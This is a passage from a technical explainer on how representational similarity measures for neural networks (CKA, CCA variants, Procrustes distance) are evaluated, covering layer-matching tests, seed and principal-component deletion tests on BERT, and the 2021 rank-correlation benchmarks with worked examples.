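| CKA, Gaussian kernel, 0.2 | 80.6 | 76.5 | 73.1 | 70.5 | 76.2 |
| CKA, Gaussian kernel, 0.4 | 99.1 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |
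| CKA, Gaussian kernel, 0.8 | 99.3 | 80.8 | 95.8 | 93.6 | 90.0 |
| Random guessing | 11.1 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

On Tiny-10, linear CKA made about six errors in 810 matches. Normalisation, which removes overall scale, was essential. Without it, the numerator of CKA reached only 22.2% accuracy. The Gaussian kernel did as well as the linear one at the two larger bandwidths but worse at the smallest.

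PWCCA scored 11.1%, exactly what a measure would score by selecting the same layer every time, since that choice is right for one layer in nine. Mean CCA did worse than guessing, so it must have consistently favoured wrong layers. Kornblith and colleagues tried a range of variance thresholds for SVCCA, but none revealed the layer structure.

### The Transformer result

The same paper's appendix repeats the test on ten Transformers trained to translate English into German. The Transformer is the architecture behind most language models. Each model's encoder, which reads the source sentence, had 12 sublayers, alternating between self-attention, which combines information from different words, and feed-forward, which processes each word separately. Each sublayer normalises its input, rescales each channel, applies the attention or feed-forward step, and adds the result to its original input.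 Kornblith and colleagues recorded the representation after each of these four operations, using 75,804 tokens (words or parts of words) from 3,000 sentences.

Every measure did far better than chance. PWCCA had the highest score after the attention or feed-forward step, and even mean CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points. Kornblith and colleagues single out CKA with a Gaussian kernel and the mean squared canonical correlation as slightly better than the rest.

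Because of their invariance, both plain CCA scores are the same before and after the scaling step, while linear CKA rises from 78.6% to 95.6%. After scaling, CKA also shows that attention sublayers resemble other attention sublayers more than feed-forward ones. This pattern recurs across seeds but does not appear with the other measures. CCA could therefore pass the test without revealing a consistent feature of the networks.

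The two experiments differ in architecture, task, inputs and layer width, so the contrast cannot show which of these helped CCA. Width is a plausible candidate. If each position in each channel counts as a neuron, Tiny-10's layers range from 16,384 neurons down to 64, whereas all the Transformer's layers have the same width. For two unrelated random representations of $n$ inputs, the expected mean squared canonical correlation is

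$$\frac{p_2}{n-1},$$

where $p_2$ is the width of the wider layer. The Tiny-10 test used the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. By chance alone, a layer of 4,096 neurons would score about 0.33 with a layer of 16,384 neurons, but only 0.08 with a layer of its own width. The correct layer would have to overcome that difference. Width is unlikely to be the whole explanation, however, because SVCCA also failed at thresholds that remove many directions.

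Later repetitions of the test confirm CKA's advantage only on small convolutional networks. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, trained ten copies each of two image classifiers on CIFAR-10. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network with residual connections, which add a block's input to its output, and ViT-Ti is a small vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, used Tiny-10 again, with eight layers and 1,024 images, and required the correct layer to be the best match in both directions.

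| Measure | Tiny-10, 2019 | Tiny-10, 2026 | ResNet-18 | ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 94.4 | 96.1 | 34.8 |
| Procrustes distance | – | 66.0 | 19.2 | 18.3 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | – | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| CCA, mean of squares | 10.6 | 12.5 | – | – |
| One layer in all | 11.1 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 8.3 |

The bottom row gives the score for always selecting the same layer, and the CCA scores in the later experiments equal it exactly. Theorem 1 would be enough to explain this for Tiny-10 if each position counts as a neuron, because every convolutional layer would then have more neurons than there are images (1,024). The low Procrustes scores from Balogh and Jelasity may partly reflect the overall size of the activations, since their formula does not scale them to unit norm.

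On the vision Transformer, linear CKA fell to 34.8%, and Balogh and Jelasity found that every measure they tried performed poorly. The high scores on translation encoders therefore do not extend to Transformers in general. A layer-matching score describes how a measure performs on one architecture, with representations taken from one point in each layer and one set of inputs.

### Whether corresponding layers should be most similar

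The assumption is plausible because corresponding layers have the same width and the same number of processing steps before and after them. Model stitching provides some evidence that does not depend on a similarity score. This method uses a simple learned transformation to feed one network's activations into the remaining layers of another, then measures the combined network's accuracy. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) joined networks from different seeds at the same layer, using Tiny-10 and two other convolutional designs. Even in the worst case, after the first convolutional layer of a ResNet-20, the combined network kept 80% of the second network's accuracy.

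This shows that corresponding layers are compatible, but the test also requires them to be more similar than any other pair. *Model Stitching* (2023) extended the method to layers at different depths and found that a layer could also replace all the proportionally earlier layers of the other network with high accuracy. By that standard, a layer can be similar to several layers of the other network.

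Balogh and Jelasity attribute such results to training the connecting transformation for accuracy, which can produce activations that never normally occur in the receiving network but that it still classifies correctly. When they stitched each network to itself, the best match for a ResNet-18 layer was that same layer in only 63.75% of cases. This is stronger evidence against stitching as a similarity measure than a failure to match layers across seeds, because a layer is certainly identical to itself.

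Evidence from language models is more favourable to the assumption. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares many models by the overlap of nearest neighbours and reports that the most similar layers lie at about the same proportion of total depth. The pattern is weaker among later layers, which all resemble one another. Since this evidence comes from another similarity measure, it is not an independent check on such measures in general.

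The assumption becomes doubtful when a network has redundant layers. Kornblith and colleagues made a larger convolutional network deeper by repeating its layers. Doubling the depth raised accuracy from 93.9% to 94.8%, but repeating the layers eight times lowered it to 91.3%. In the deepest version, more than half of the network was very similar to the last layer, as measured by CKA. They confirmed the redundancy by training a simple classifier on each layer and finding that classifier accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. If layers 40 and 41 are nearly identical, matching layer 40 to layer 41 is not a meaningful error, but the test counts it as one.

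Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, found a related problem in ResNets that were large relative to their training data. These networks contained long runs of layers with very similar representations, dominated by a single principal component. Removing blocks from the middle stage had little effect on accuracy. The runs appeared with every seed, but their size and position varied, and by CKA their representations were highly dissimilar between seeds. The corresponding layer in another network may therefore not be the correct match for a layer in one of these runs.

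Residual connections can also make layers hard to tell apart, because each addition carries the earlier representation forward. In a ResNet, Kornblith and colleagues found that representations taken after these additions resembled one another, while those inside the blocks did not. In the Transformer test, taking representations after the residual addition instead of before it lowered the accuracy of linear regression from 76.0% to 36.9% and that of linear CKA from 86.0% to 73.6%. CKA with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 0.4 still reached 98.1% there, so the information needed to match the layers was still present.

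### Ordering layers and interpreting values

The test depends only on which layer scores highest. Replacing every CKA value $s$ with $0.9 + 0.1s$ would put all the scores between 0.9 and 1 and leave the accuracy at 99.3%. Passing the test therefore shows that a measure can order the layers of a network, but not what a value such as 0.8 means.

The test also provides little evidence of how well a measure compares different models at the same layer. Early and late layers of a classifier differ greatly, so a measure may distinguish them but miss smaller differences between two versions of the same layer. Kornblith and colleagues nevertheless used CKA for such comparisons and concluded, for example, that wider networks learn more similar representations. That conclusion depends on the size of the scores, which layer matching does not validate.

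Csiszárik and colleagues showed that CKA values can be only loosely related to performance. They stitched a ResNet to itself with a transformation that initially changed nothing, then trained the transformation to lower CKA while preserving the network's accuracy. CKA fell below 0.7 with accuracy essentially unchanged. For comparison, CKA averaged 0.922 between stitched pairs of ResNets trained from different seeds.

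### CKA as a default

Later papers cite the layer-matching result as a reason to choose CKA. Nguyen and colleagues, one of whom helped produce that result, adopted linear CKA in 2020, saying that the earlier work had validated it for this purpose. Csiszárik and colleagues called CKA the state of the art in 2021 and focused on it because the other measures had failed to match layers. Both summaries omit the Transformer result, but both papers study convolutional networks, where CKA's advantage was clear.

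Researchers also used the test to validate new measures. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) used five ResNet-18 models to show that its modified CKA still matched corresponding layers. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani tested a measure based on sensitivity to small changes in the input. Their measure reached 93.8%, close to linear CKA, and they describe the experiment as a coherence check.

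Later papers have also favored CKA in settings that the original experiment did not cover. *AttnDiff* (2026), which compares language models to detect whether one derives from another, cites the 2019 sanity check in support of CKA, even though CCA had done well on Transformers. As further evidence, it reports that unrelated models scored 0.16 under CKA, 0.24 under SVCCA and 0.31 under CCA. *MIPIC* (2026) cites the 2019 paper for the claim that CCA is sensitive to simple transformations of the features, but that paper's main objection was nearly the opposite, that CCA ignores too many transformations.

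In October 2026, *When Does Depth Help?* compared layers of models for tabular data using linear CKA and the cosine similarity of individual inputs. *How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (2026) applied CKA to numerical representations of scientific articles, correcting for the inflation of scores in finite samples, and also reported Procrustes similarity.

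## Two intuitive tests that favour opposite measures

The layer-matching test mainly checks whether random differences between seeds distort a measure's results, not whether the measure responds when a representation loses something important. Ding and colleagues wanted to test for both. They treat a distance as an implicit judgment of whether two representations are essentially the same or differ in an important way. Like a medical test, this judgment can miss something real or report something that isn't there. Sensitivity is a measure's response to changes that matter, and specificity is its lack of response to changes that do not.

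Counting either kind of error requires knowing which changes matter. Before building a more formal benchmark, Ding and colleagues tested the measures against two intuitions. Networks trained on the same data from different seeds should count as similar, and a representation should count as different once it has lost principal components that affect accuracy. PWCCA fails the first test, and CKA fails the second.

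Both tests use BERT base, a language model with 12 layers of 768 neurons, pretrained on text but not fine-tuned for a particular task. Ding and colleagues turn CKA and PWCCA into distances by subtracting each score from one.

### The seed test

For the specificity test, Ding and colleagues took two BERT models that differed only in their random seed. They computed the distance from every layer of the first model to every layer of both models, and averaged the results over five separate pairs. A measure passes if corresponding layers of the two models are close relative to the distances between layers of the same model, though there is no fixed cut-off.

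The paper looks closely at layer 7. Under PWCCA, the layer 7 representations of two networks trained from different seeds are farther apart than layers 1 and 7 of the same network. Under CKA, the distance between seeds is smaller than the distance between two layers of one network that are three layers apart. Procrustes distance has some specificity, but less than CKA, because two layers of one network must be four or five layers apart before the distance between them exceeds the distance between seeds.

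The seed test is stricter than layer matching. Suppose a measure puts layer 7 of one network at distance 0.40 from layer 7 of a network trained from another seed, at least 0.45 from that network's other layers, and at most 0.30 from every layer of its own network. For this layer, the measure would pass the layer-matching test, because every candidate comes from the other network and the change of seed affects all of them. It would fail the seed test, which compares the distance between seeds with the distances between layers of one network. PWCCA can therefore match the layers of translation Transformers well, as Kornblith and colleagues found, and still fail the seed test on BERT. Klabunde and colleagues later found that PWCCA separates BERT's layers well, so this failure does not mean that it cannot detect depth.

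### The deletion test

For the sensitivity test, Ding and colleagues damage a representation on purpose and check when each measure responds. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take one layer of a BERT model and compute its principal components.
2. Delete the $k$ smallest components, starting with $k = 0$ and increasing it.
3. For each $k$, compute the distance between the full representation and what remains.
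4. Separately, measure the probing accuracy of what remains, using a linear classifier.

The classifier predicts whether a sentence from SST-2, a collection of film reviews, is favourable or unfavourable. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and the classifier reaches 80% when it uses the full representation of the last layer.

A distance of, say, 0.1 means different things under different measures, so Ding and colleagues need a separate threshold for each. They use the measure's own average distance between networks with different seeds. If $X_{-k}$ is the representation after the deletion of $k$ components, the damage counts as detectable when

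$$d(X, X_{-k}) > d_{\text{seed}} .$$

Ideally, a measure crosses its threshold before accuracy has fallen far. The table shows where each measure crosses its threshold in the last layer. The number of components left and the share of accuracy lost are calculated from the reported percentages.

| Measure | Components deleted | Components left, out of 768 | Probing accuracy | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
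|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | About 346 | 75% | 17% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | About 115 | 70% | 33% |
| CKA | 97% | About 23 | 63% | 57% |

The damage measured by CKA exceeds the effect of changing the seed only after the classifier has lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. In their introduction, Ding and colleagues make the stronger claim that CKA misses changes in all but the top 10 components.

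The percentages depend on how fast the distance grows during deletion and how high the threshold is. Suppose two measures both give a distance of 0.20 after half the components are deleted. If the distance between seeds is 0.10 under one measure and 0.30 under the other, only the first detects the damage. A larger distance between seeds therefore means a higher threshold, which makes PWCCA's early detection more impressive. CKA gives a small distance between seeds, so its threshold is low, but it still needs the most deletion to exceed it.

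The threshold also links the two tests, because it treats the difference between seeds as harmless noise, which is the premise of the seed test. But the size of that difference depends on training. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, a 2026 paper on networks trained on different numbers of tasks, found that CKA between seeds rises with the number of tasks. For networks trained on two tasks, the lowest CKA between seeds was 0.89. If representations from different seeds were more similar, the same measure would have a lower threshold, and the same damage would be detectable earlier.

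### A worked example with shared directions

To explain the split, Ding and colleagues consider two representations with the same singular vectors but different singular values, so both contain the same patterns over the inputs and differ only in how strong each pattern is. Each singular value $\sigma_i$ is the square root of $\lambda_i$, the sum of squares that component $i$ accounts for.

Let $X$ have three neurons, each carrying one component, with singular values (10, 3, 1). Deleting the two smaller components of $X$ gives $Y$, with singular values (10, 0, 0). The norm of $X$ is $\sqrt{100 + 9 + 1} = \sqrt{110} \approx 10.49$. Scaling both to unit norm gives singular values (0.953, 0.286, 0.095) for $X$ and (1, 0, 0) for $Y$.

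For Procrustes distance, no rotation can improve the match, because the shared patterns already line up. The squared distance is the sum of the squared differences between the singular values:

$$d^2_{\text{Proc}} = (0.953 - 1)^2 + 0.286^2 + 0.095^2 \approx 0.002 + 0.082 + 0.009 = 0.093 .$$

CKA works with the squares of the singular values, which are (0.909, 0.082, 0.009) for $X$ and (1, 0, 0) for $Y$. It takes the cosine of the angle between these two lists:

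$$d_{\text{CKA}} = 1 - \frac{0.909}{\sqrt{0.909^2 + 0.082^2 + 0.009^2}} \approx 1 - 0.996 = 0.004 .$$

For PWCCA, the strong pattern appears in both representations, so its canonical correlation is 1. The other two patterns are missing from $Y$ and count as correlations of 0. The weight of each pattern is the sum of its inner products with the neurons of $X$, here 10, 3 and 1 (scaling the matrix changes all three by the same factor). The distance is then

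$$d_{\text{PWCCA}} = 1 - \frac{10 \times 1 + 3 \times 0 + 1 \times 0}{10 + 3 + 1} = 1 - \frac{10}{14} \approx 0.286 .$$

The PWCCA calculation depends on two conventions. The weights must come from the full representation, since weights from $Y$ would all fall on the one surviving pattern and give a distance of 0. The missing directions must also count as having zero correlation, since averaging over only the surviving directions would give a distance of 0 too. The example also takes each missing direction to be one principal component, because CCA does not determine the individual directions when their correlations are equal.

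The same steps give a general rule for deletion. When one keeps only the $m$ largest components,

$$d_{\text{CKA}} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le m}\sigma_i^4}{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}}, \qquad
d^2_{\text{Proc}} = 2 - 2\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le m}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}}, \qquad
d_{\text{PWCCA}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i\le m}\sigma_i}{\sum_i\sigma_i} .$$

The measures raise the singular values to different powers. A higher power gives the strongest component a larger share of the total. At the other extreme, plain mean CCA counts every component equally.

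| Measure | Contribution of each component | Share of the strongest component | Distance after deleting the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | $\sigma^4$ | 99.2% | 0.004 |
| Procrustes, squared | $\sigma^2$ | 90.9% | 0.093 |
| PWCCA | $\sigma$ | 71.4% | 0.286 |
| Mean CCA | 1 | 33.3% | 0.667 |

In a real network, neurons mix several components, so a component's weight in PWCCA also depends on how widely it is spread across the neurons. The formulas for CKA and Procrustes distance still hold, because rotation doesn't change either measure.

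Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derive the same contrast for a different kind of damage, in which one component is replaced with random noise of equal variance. This lowers CKA in proportion to the square of the component's variance. It lowers normalised Bures similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two representations after the best rotation, in proportion to the variance itself. Measurements on five sets of recordings from monkey brains matched both relationships. Replacing the middle component of $X$ with noise would lower CKA to about 0.992 and normalised Bures similarity to about 0.918.

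### When CCA finds no difference

PWCCA's sensitivity in the deletion test depends on removing components completely. Suppose that $Y$ has singular values (10, 0.001, 0.001) instead of (10, 0, 0). The correlation between $3u_2$, the second pattern as it appears in $X$, and $0.001u_2$, the same pattern in $Y$, is

$$\frac{\langle 3u_2,\; 0.001u_2\rangle}{\|3u_2\|\,\|0.001u_2\|} = \frac{0.003}{0.003} = 1 .$$

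The strengths cancel for this pattern and the other two, so all three correlations are 1, as is every weighted average of them. The distance is therefore 0 under PWCCA and both plain versions of CCA. It would also be 0 for any other non-zero singular values, including (1, 3, 10), which reverses the order of importance. Ding and colleagues point out that every CCA measure they study behaves this way.

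| Singular values of $Y$ | CKA distance | Squared Procrustes distance | PWCCA distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0) | 0.004 | 0.093 | 0.286 |
| (10, 0.001, 0.001) | 0.004 | 0.093 | 0 |
| (1, 3, 10) | 0.972 | 1.473 | 0 |

Shrinking the weak components almost to nothing therefore leaves PWCCA at 0, while removing them entirely raises it to 0.286. Procrustes distance and CKA hardly change between those two cases. If the deletion test shrank components to a tiny fraction of their size instead of removing them, PWCCA would be completely insensitive to the change. It is less clear that this would be a fault, since a linear classifier with large enough weights could still read the shrunken components.

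### Why the seed test reverses the ranking

Ding and colleagues suggest that changing the seed adds noise mainly to the unimportant components, whereas layers of the same network tend to preserve these components. CCA may then give the noisy components too much weight. This fits Kornblith and colleagues' earlier observation that networks from different seeds share their large principal components.

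We can illustrate this suggestion by comparing $X$ from the three-component example with two invented representations. The first comes from another seed. It has the same singular values (10, 3, 1) and the same strong pattern as $X$, but its two weak patterns are unrelated to those in $X$. The second comes from a distant layer of the same network as $X$ and keeps all three patterns, but its singular values are (6, 5, 4).

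| Comparison with $X$ | CKA distance | Squared Procrustes distance | PWCCA distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same layer, other seed | 0.008 | 0.182 | 0.286 |
| Distant layer, same network | 0.180 | 0.283 | 0 |

PWCCA places the other seed further away than the distant layer, as it does in BERT. CKA places the distant layer much further away than the other seed, because the weak patterns barely affect it. Procrustes distance gives the same order as CKA, but with a much smaller gap.

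These distances between seeds also serve as thresholds for the deletion test. Deleting the two weak components of $X$ gave distances of 0.004 under CKA and 0.093 under Procrustes, about half their thresholds of 0.008 and 0.182. Under PWCCA the distance was 0.286, which only just reaches the threshold. Giving weight to weak components therefore makes PWCCA do worse on the seed test but better on the deletion test.

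### Choosing a test to suit a measure

A researcher who ran only the seed test could present CKA as the better measure, because it detects that two networks are nearly the same despite their different seeds and PWCCA does not. The deletion test alone would support the opposite choice, since PWCCA detects a loss of five points of accuracy while CKA fails to detect a much larger one. Both conclusions would rest on real results from BERT. In *Neural Network Representations*, a blog post about the work, Ding and Steinhardt (2021) conclude that by choosing among intuitive tests, "we can make any method look good". Procrustes distance comes second in both tests, so neither test alone would give much reason to recommend it.

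The ranking of the measures can also depend on which components a test deletes. Ding and colleagues deleted the smallest components first, the order least favourable to CKA. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Stability*, removed only the largest component from representations and found that their CKA with the originals fell to 0.27. For a single representation, the formula above would imply that this component held about 93% of the sum of $\sigma^4$, since $0.27^2 \approx 0.07$. In the three-component example, deleting the largest component gives a distance of 0.91 under CKA and 0.71 under PWCCA, whereas deleting the smaller two gives a larger distance under PWCCA.

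CKA is therefore insensitive to weak components, but not to deletion in general. Whether this is a defect depends on what the weak components contain.

### Evidence for the premises

The deletion test has the better-supported premise, because measured accuracy fell as components were deleted. At least some of the smaller components therefore held information about whether a review was favourable. Cloos and colleagues found further support in neuroscience, by adjusting random noise until its similarity to brain recordings was close to the maximum. In one dataset, monkeys had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Even when the artificial data had a CKA near 1 with the recordings, a linear classifier was less accurate at identifying which of the two the animal was attending to from the artificial data than from the recordings.

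The drop in accuracy does not show how large a distance should be. Ding and colleagues ask that distances be large once accuracy has fallen "substantially", but they don't say whether that means five points or seventeen. The percentages come from the last layer and a single classification task, and a component that is useless for judging reviews might matter for grammar, or the reverse. Morcos and colleagues treated directions that kept changing late in training as noise. Someone who regards most weak directions the same way could accept a small distance after half the components are deleted.

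The choice of classifier may also favour CCA. A linear classifier without a penalty on large weights can compensate for any invertible linear map, and CCA is invariant to the same maps. Using such a classifier to decide which changes matter partly assumes that the strength of a component is unimportant, and CCA and CKA differ on that assumption.

In the seed test, a small distance between networks trained from different seeds is correct only if the networks learned nearly the same thing. The evidence that they did is less direct. Ding and colleagues note that such networks make highly correlated predictions on data like their training data, but networks can make similar predictions with different representations, and the test doesn't independently measure how similar the representations are.

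Earlier work had treated the distance between networks trained from different seeds as an empirical question. Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, varying the seed within each group and the width between groups. Using PWCCA, they found that wider networks were more similar to one another. Groups with smaller distances were also more accurate, and the correlation between distance and test accuracy across pairs of networks was −0.96. In another experiment, they trained some networks on the correct labels and others on a fixed set of random labels, which the networks had to memorise. In the later layers, the networks trained on correct labels were more similar to one another than those trained on random labels. A measure that gave every pair of seeds the same small distance would not have shown either result.

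Some later papers nevertheless treat stability across seeds as a merit in itself. *POUR* (2025), which proposes a way to remove learned information from a network, defends its use of CKA by arguing that similarities between inputs are far more stable across seeds than the activations of individual neurons. It also proves that CKA stays close to 1 when one scales the neurons by slightly different factors. This is useful if the distortion is random noise, but it would also hide a small distortion that mattered.

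Ding and colleagues warn that both intuitions need refinement, and they replace the two tests with rank correlations between distance and accuracy. They do this partly because of results from 100 BERT models that other researchers had trained further on MNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random seed for the further training. They were about equally accurate on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy on HANS, a set of sentences designed to defeat simple word-matching rules, ranged from 0 to nearly 60%.

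## Scoring measures by how well they track behaviour

In the HANS result, networks that differed only in their seed behaved very differently, which undermines the seed test. Ding and colleagues therefore looked for a standard that does not depend on judging which representations should count as similar. They measured how well each representation or network performs a task, then scored every similarity measure by how closely its distances follow the differences in performance.

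### The case against relying on intuition

A researcher who relies only on intuitive tests can choose one that a favoured measure passes. Ding and colleagues take this concern from *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), which critiques methods for explaining how neural networks reach their outputs. Leavitt and Morcos argue that the field relies too much on intuition and too rarely tests falsifiable hypotheses. They also warn about "researcher degrees of freedom", Simmons and colleagues' (2011) term for the many choices in a study, such as which observations to exclude, that can lead to misleading conclusions.

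One of their two case studies concerns saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision, such as the ears in a picture of a cat. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) gave networks new random weights and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. A simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network, often produced similar maps. People naturally notice edges, so the maps looked right whether or not they reflected anything about the network.

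Leavitt and Morcos recommend turning intuitions into predictions that an experiment could refute. Their example starts with the claim that neurons selective for a particular feature, such as curves, are the "foundation" of a network's function. No experiment could refute this, because "foundation" is too vague. A better hypothesis is that removing such neurons will lower test accuracy. Their strongest version is that accuracy will fall in proportion to the neurons' selectivity, and it includes a comparison with the effect of removing directions that combine many neurons.

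The claim that a similarity measure captures what matters in a representation is vague. Ding and colleagues replace it with the testable prediction that representations a measure places further from the most accurate one should generally be less accurate. The measures they tested include PWCCA, which Morcos helped propose in 2018.

Leavitt and Morcos regard intuition as the starting point for hypotheses, and two of the 2021 benchmarks are numerical versions of the intuitive seed and deletion tests. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) uses the same central criterion, that differences in behaviour should correspond to differences in representational similarity. Differences that only reflect how two networks were produced should matter less.

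Researchers must still choose the networks and tasks for a benchmark, but once these choices are public, anyone can test a new measure on the same material. Ding and colleagues released 44.3 GB of representations, distances and accuracies from their experiments.

Interpretability research as a whole has only partly met the standard that Leavitt and Morcos set. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that methods that study causes and mechanisms inside networks come closer, but describes their hypotheses as only weakly to moderately falsifiable. The paper recommends predictable effects and clear criteria for success or failure. The 2021 benchmarks score each measure but set no pass mark, so they mainly show which measures do better than others.

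### The rank-correlation procedure

The procedure needs a set $S$ of representations and a function $f$ that assigns a performance score to each. The score can be the probing accuracy of the representation itself or the accuracy of the whole network that it comes from. Ding and colleagues then follow four steps:

1. Collect representations that differ in some respect, such as layer depth or random seed.
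2. Take the representation with the highest score as the reference, $A$.
3. For every representation $B$ in the set, compute the performance gap $|f(A) - f(B)|$ and the distance $d(A, B)$.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the gaps and the distances.

Because the reference has the highest score, the procedure amounts to asking whether performance falls as distance from the best representation grows.

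In the following invented example, the reference has an accuracy of 90%.

| Representation | Accuracy | Gap from the reference, in points | Distance from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 89% | 1 | 0.1 |
| B2 | 87% | 3 | 0.3 |
| B3 | 84% | 6 | 0.2 |
| B4 | 80% | 10 | 0.5 |

Four representations form six pairs. The gaps and distances put five of these pairs in the same order and disagree only about B2 and B3, so Kendall's tau is

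$$\tau = \frac{5 - 1}{6} \approx 0.67 .$$

For Spearman's rho, the gaps have ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the distances have ranks 1, 3, 2 and 4. The squared differences between the ranks add up to 2, which gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4 \times (4^2 - 1)} = 0.8 .$$

The reference also belongs to $S$, and its gap and distance are both 0. Including it here would raise tau to 0.8 and rho to 0.9, but one more point makes little difference in a set of 100.

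Only the order of the distances matters, so both correlations would stay the same if B4 were at distance 50 instead of 0.5. This lets researchers compare measures with different scales and removes the need for the deletion test's seed-based threshold. A high correlation, like success at layer matching, therefore does not show what a particular distance means.

Ding and colleagues chose the most accurate representation as the reference because networks can perform badly in different ways. Two networks with low accuracy may make different mistakes and be further from each other than either is from an accurate network. If the reference had low accuracy, distance from it might therefore have little relation to the accuracy gap, even under a good measure.

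The procedure also provides a quantitative version of the seed test. BERT's probing accuracy depends strongly on depth and only weakly on the seed, so in a set that varies both, a measure gets a high rank correlation if its distances respond mainly to depth. If a seed does change accuracy, responding to that change can raise the measure's rank correlation, whereas any response to the seed is a fault under the intuitive test.

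Ding and colleagues argue that even a good measure should score well below 1, because it has to reflect every important difference between representations and $f$ captures only one kind. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* links popular measures to average decoding over many tasks. This supports the expectation, since the average need not follow performance on any single task.

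### The four benchmarks of 2021

Ding and colleagues built four benchmarks totalling 30,480 examples, each pairing a representation with one performance score. The table gives Spearman's rho for each measure. For benchmarks that cover several layers, rho is computed separately for each layer and then averaged.

| What varies | Performance score | Examples | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
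| BERT: seed and layer depth | Probing accuracy, QNLI | 120 | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| BERT: seed and layer depth | Probing accuracy, SST-2 | 120 | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| BERT: seed and deleted components | Probing accuracy, SST-2 | 700 | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on HANS | 1,200 | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on Antonymy | 800 | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
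| BERT: pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on Numerical | 800 | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| **Language average** | | 3,740 | 0.580 | 0.557 | 0.544 |
| ResNet: seed and layer depth | Probing accuracy, CIFAR-100 | 70 | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| ResNet: seed and layer depth | Probing accuracy, SVHN | 70 | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| ResNet: seed | Accuracy on CIFAR-10C | 26,600 | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |
| **Vision average** | | 26,740 | 0.303 | 0.312 | – |

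The summary table in the original paper lists CKA's rho on CIFAR-10C as 0.041, but the detailed results show that this number is Kendall's tau for Procrustes distance. The correct rho for CKA is 0.057, which raises its vision average from 0.307 to 0.312. PWCCA has no vision scores because the ResNet layers have more neurons than there are inputs.

The layer-depth benchmark uses all 12 layers of ten BERT base models, giving 120 representations. The two probing tasks are QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and SST-2, which involves classifying film reviews. CKA and Procrustes distance both do better than PWCCA, as they do in the seed test. On QNLI, Kendall's tau is 0.685 for CKA and 0.564 for PWCCA, so if there are no ties, CKA orders about 84% of pairs correctly and PWCCA about 78%. The vision version uses the 14 layers of five ResNet-14 image classifiers,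 with probes for the hundred object classes of CIFAR-100 and the house numbers in SVHN. All the correlations are lower than for BERT, and CKA and Procrustes distance are nearly equal.

For the deletion benchmark, Ding and colleagues made 14 versions of a layer from each of the ten BERT models by deleting between 0 and 767 of its 768 principal components, smallest first. They repeated this for layers 8 to 12 and left out the earlier layers, whose probing accuracy was close to chance. As in the intuitive test, PWCCA and Procrustes distance track the loss of accuracy much better than CKA does. The difference is largest in the last layer, where rho is 0.955 for PWCCA, 0.932 for Procrustes distance and 0.766 for CKA. In layer 10, rho is 0.818 for CKA and about 0.87 for the other two.

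The other two benchmarks measure the out-of-distribution accuracy of networks trained on a complete task, instead of using a separate probe. One is HANS, which the next subsection describes. The other, the most difficult benchmark, combines ten pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds to give 100 eight-layer BERT medium models. Ding and colleagues, who call this benchmark a challenge set, fine-tuned all 100 models on MNLI, a sentence-pair task, and tested them on the Antonymy and Numerical stress tests, which cover words with opposite meanings and statements about quantities.

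None of the measures does well. On Antonymy, Procrustes distance has the highest rho, 0.243, and its tau of 0.178 means it orders about 59% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. On Numerical, most correlations are not statistically significant. CKA reaches 0.260 and 0.250 in layers 6 and 7, but no more than 0.131 in any other layer.

The vision challenge set uses 100 ResNet-14 networks trained from different seeds. Their accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images averages 90.2%, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. CIFAR-10C applies 19 kinds of corruption to these images, such as noise, blur and fog. The correlations for Procrustes distance range from 0.171 for shot noise to −0.225 for altered contrast. The negative value means that networks further from the best one tended to be more accurate.

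Ding and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the poor results but test neither. Accuracy may have varied less than it did on HANS, which would make the differences harder to rank, and it may be harder to account for pretraining and fine-tuning seeds together.

### Random seeds and the HANS benchmark

The HANS benchmark uses the 100 BERT base models that differ only in their fine-tuning seed. It tests them on the part of HANS in which the second sentence repeats words from the first but does not follow from it. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge". A model that predicts that the second sentence follows whenever the words match would score 0%.

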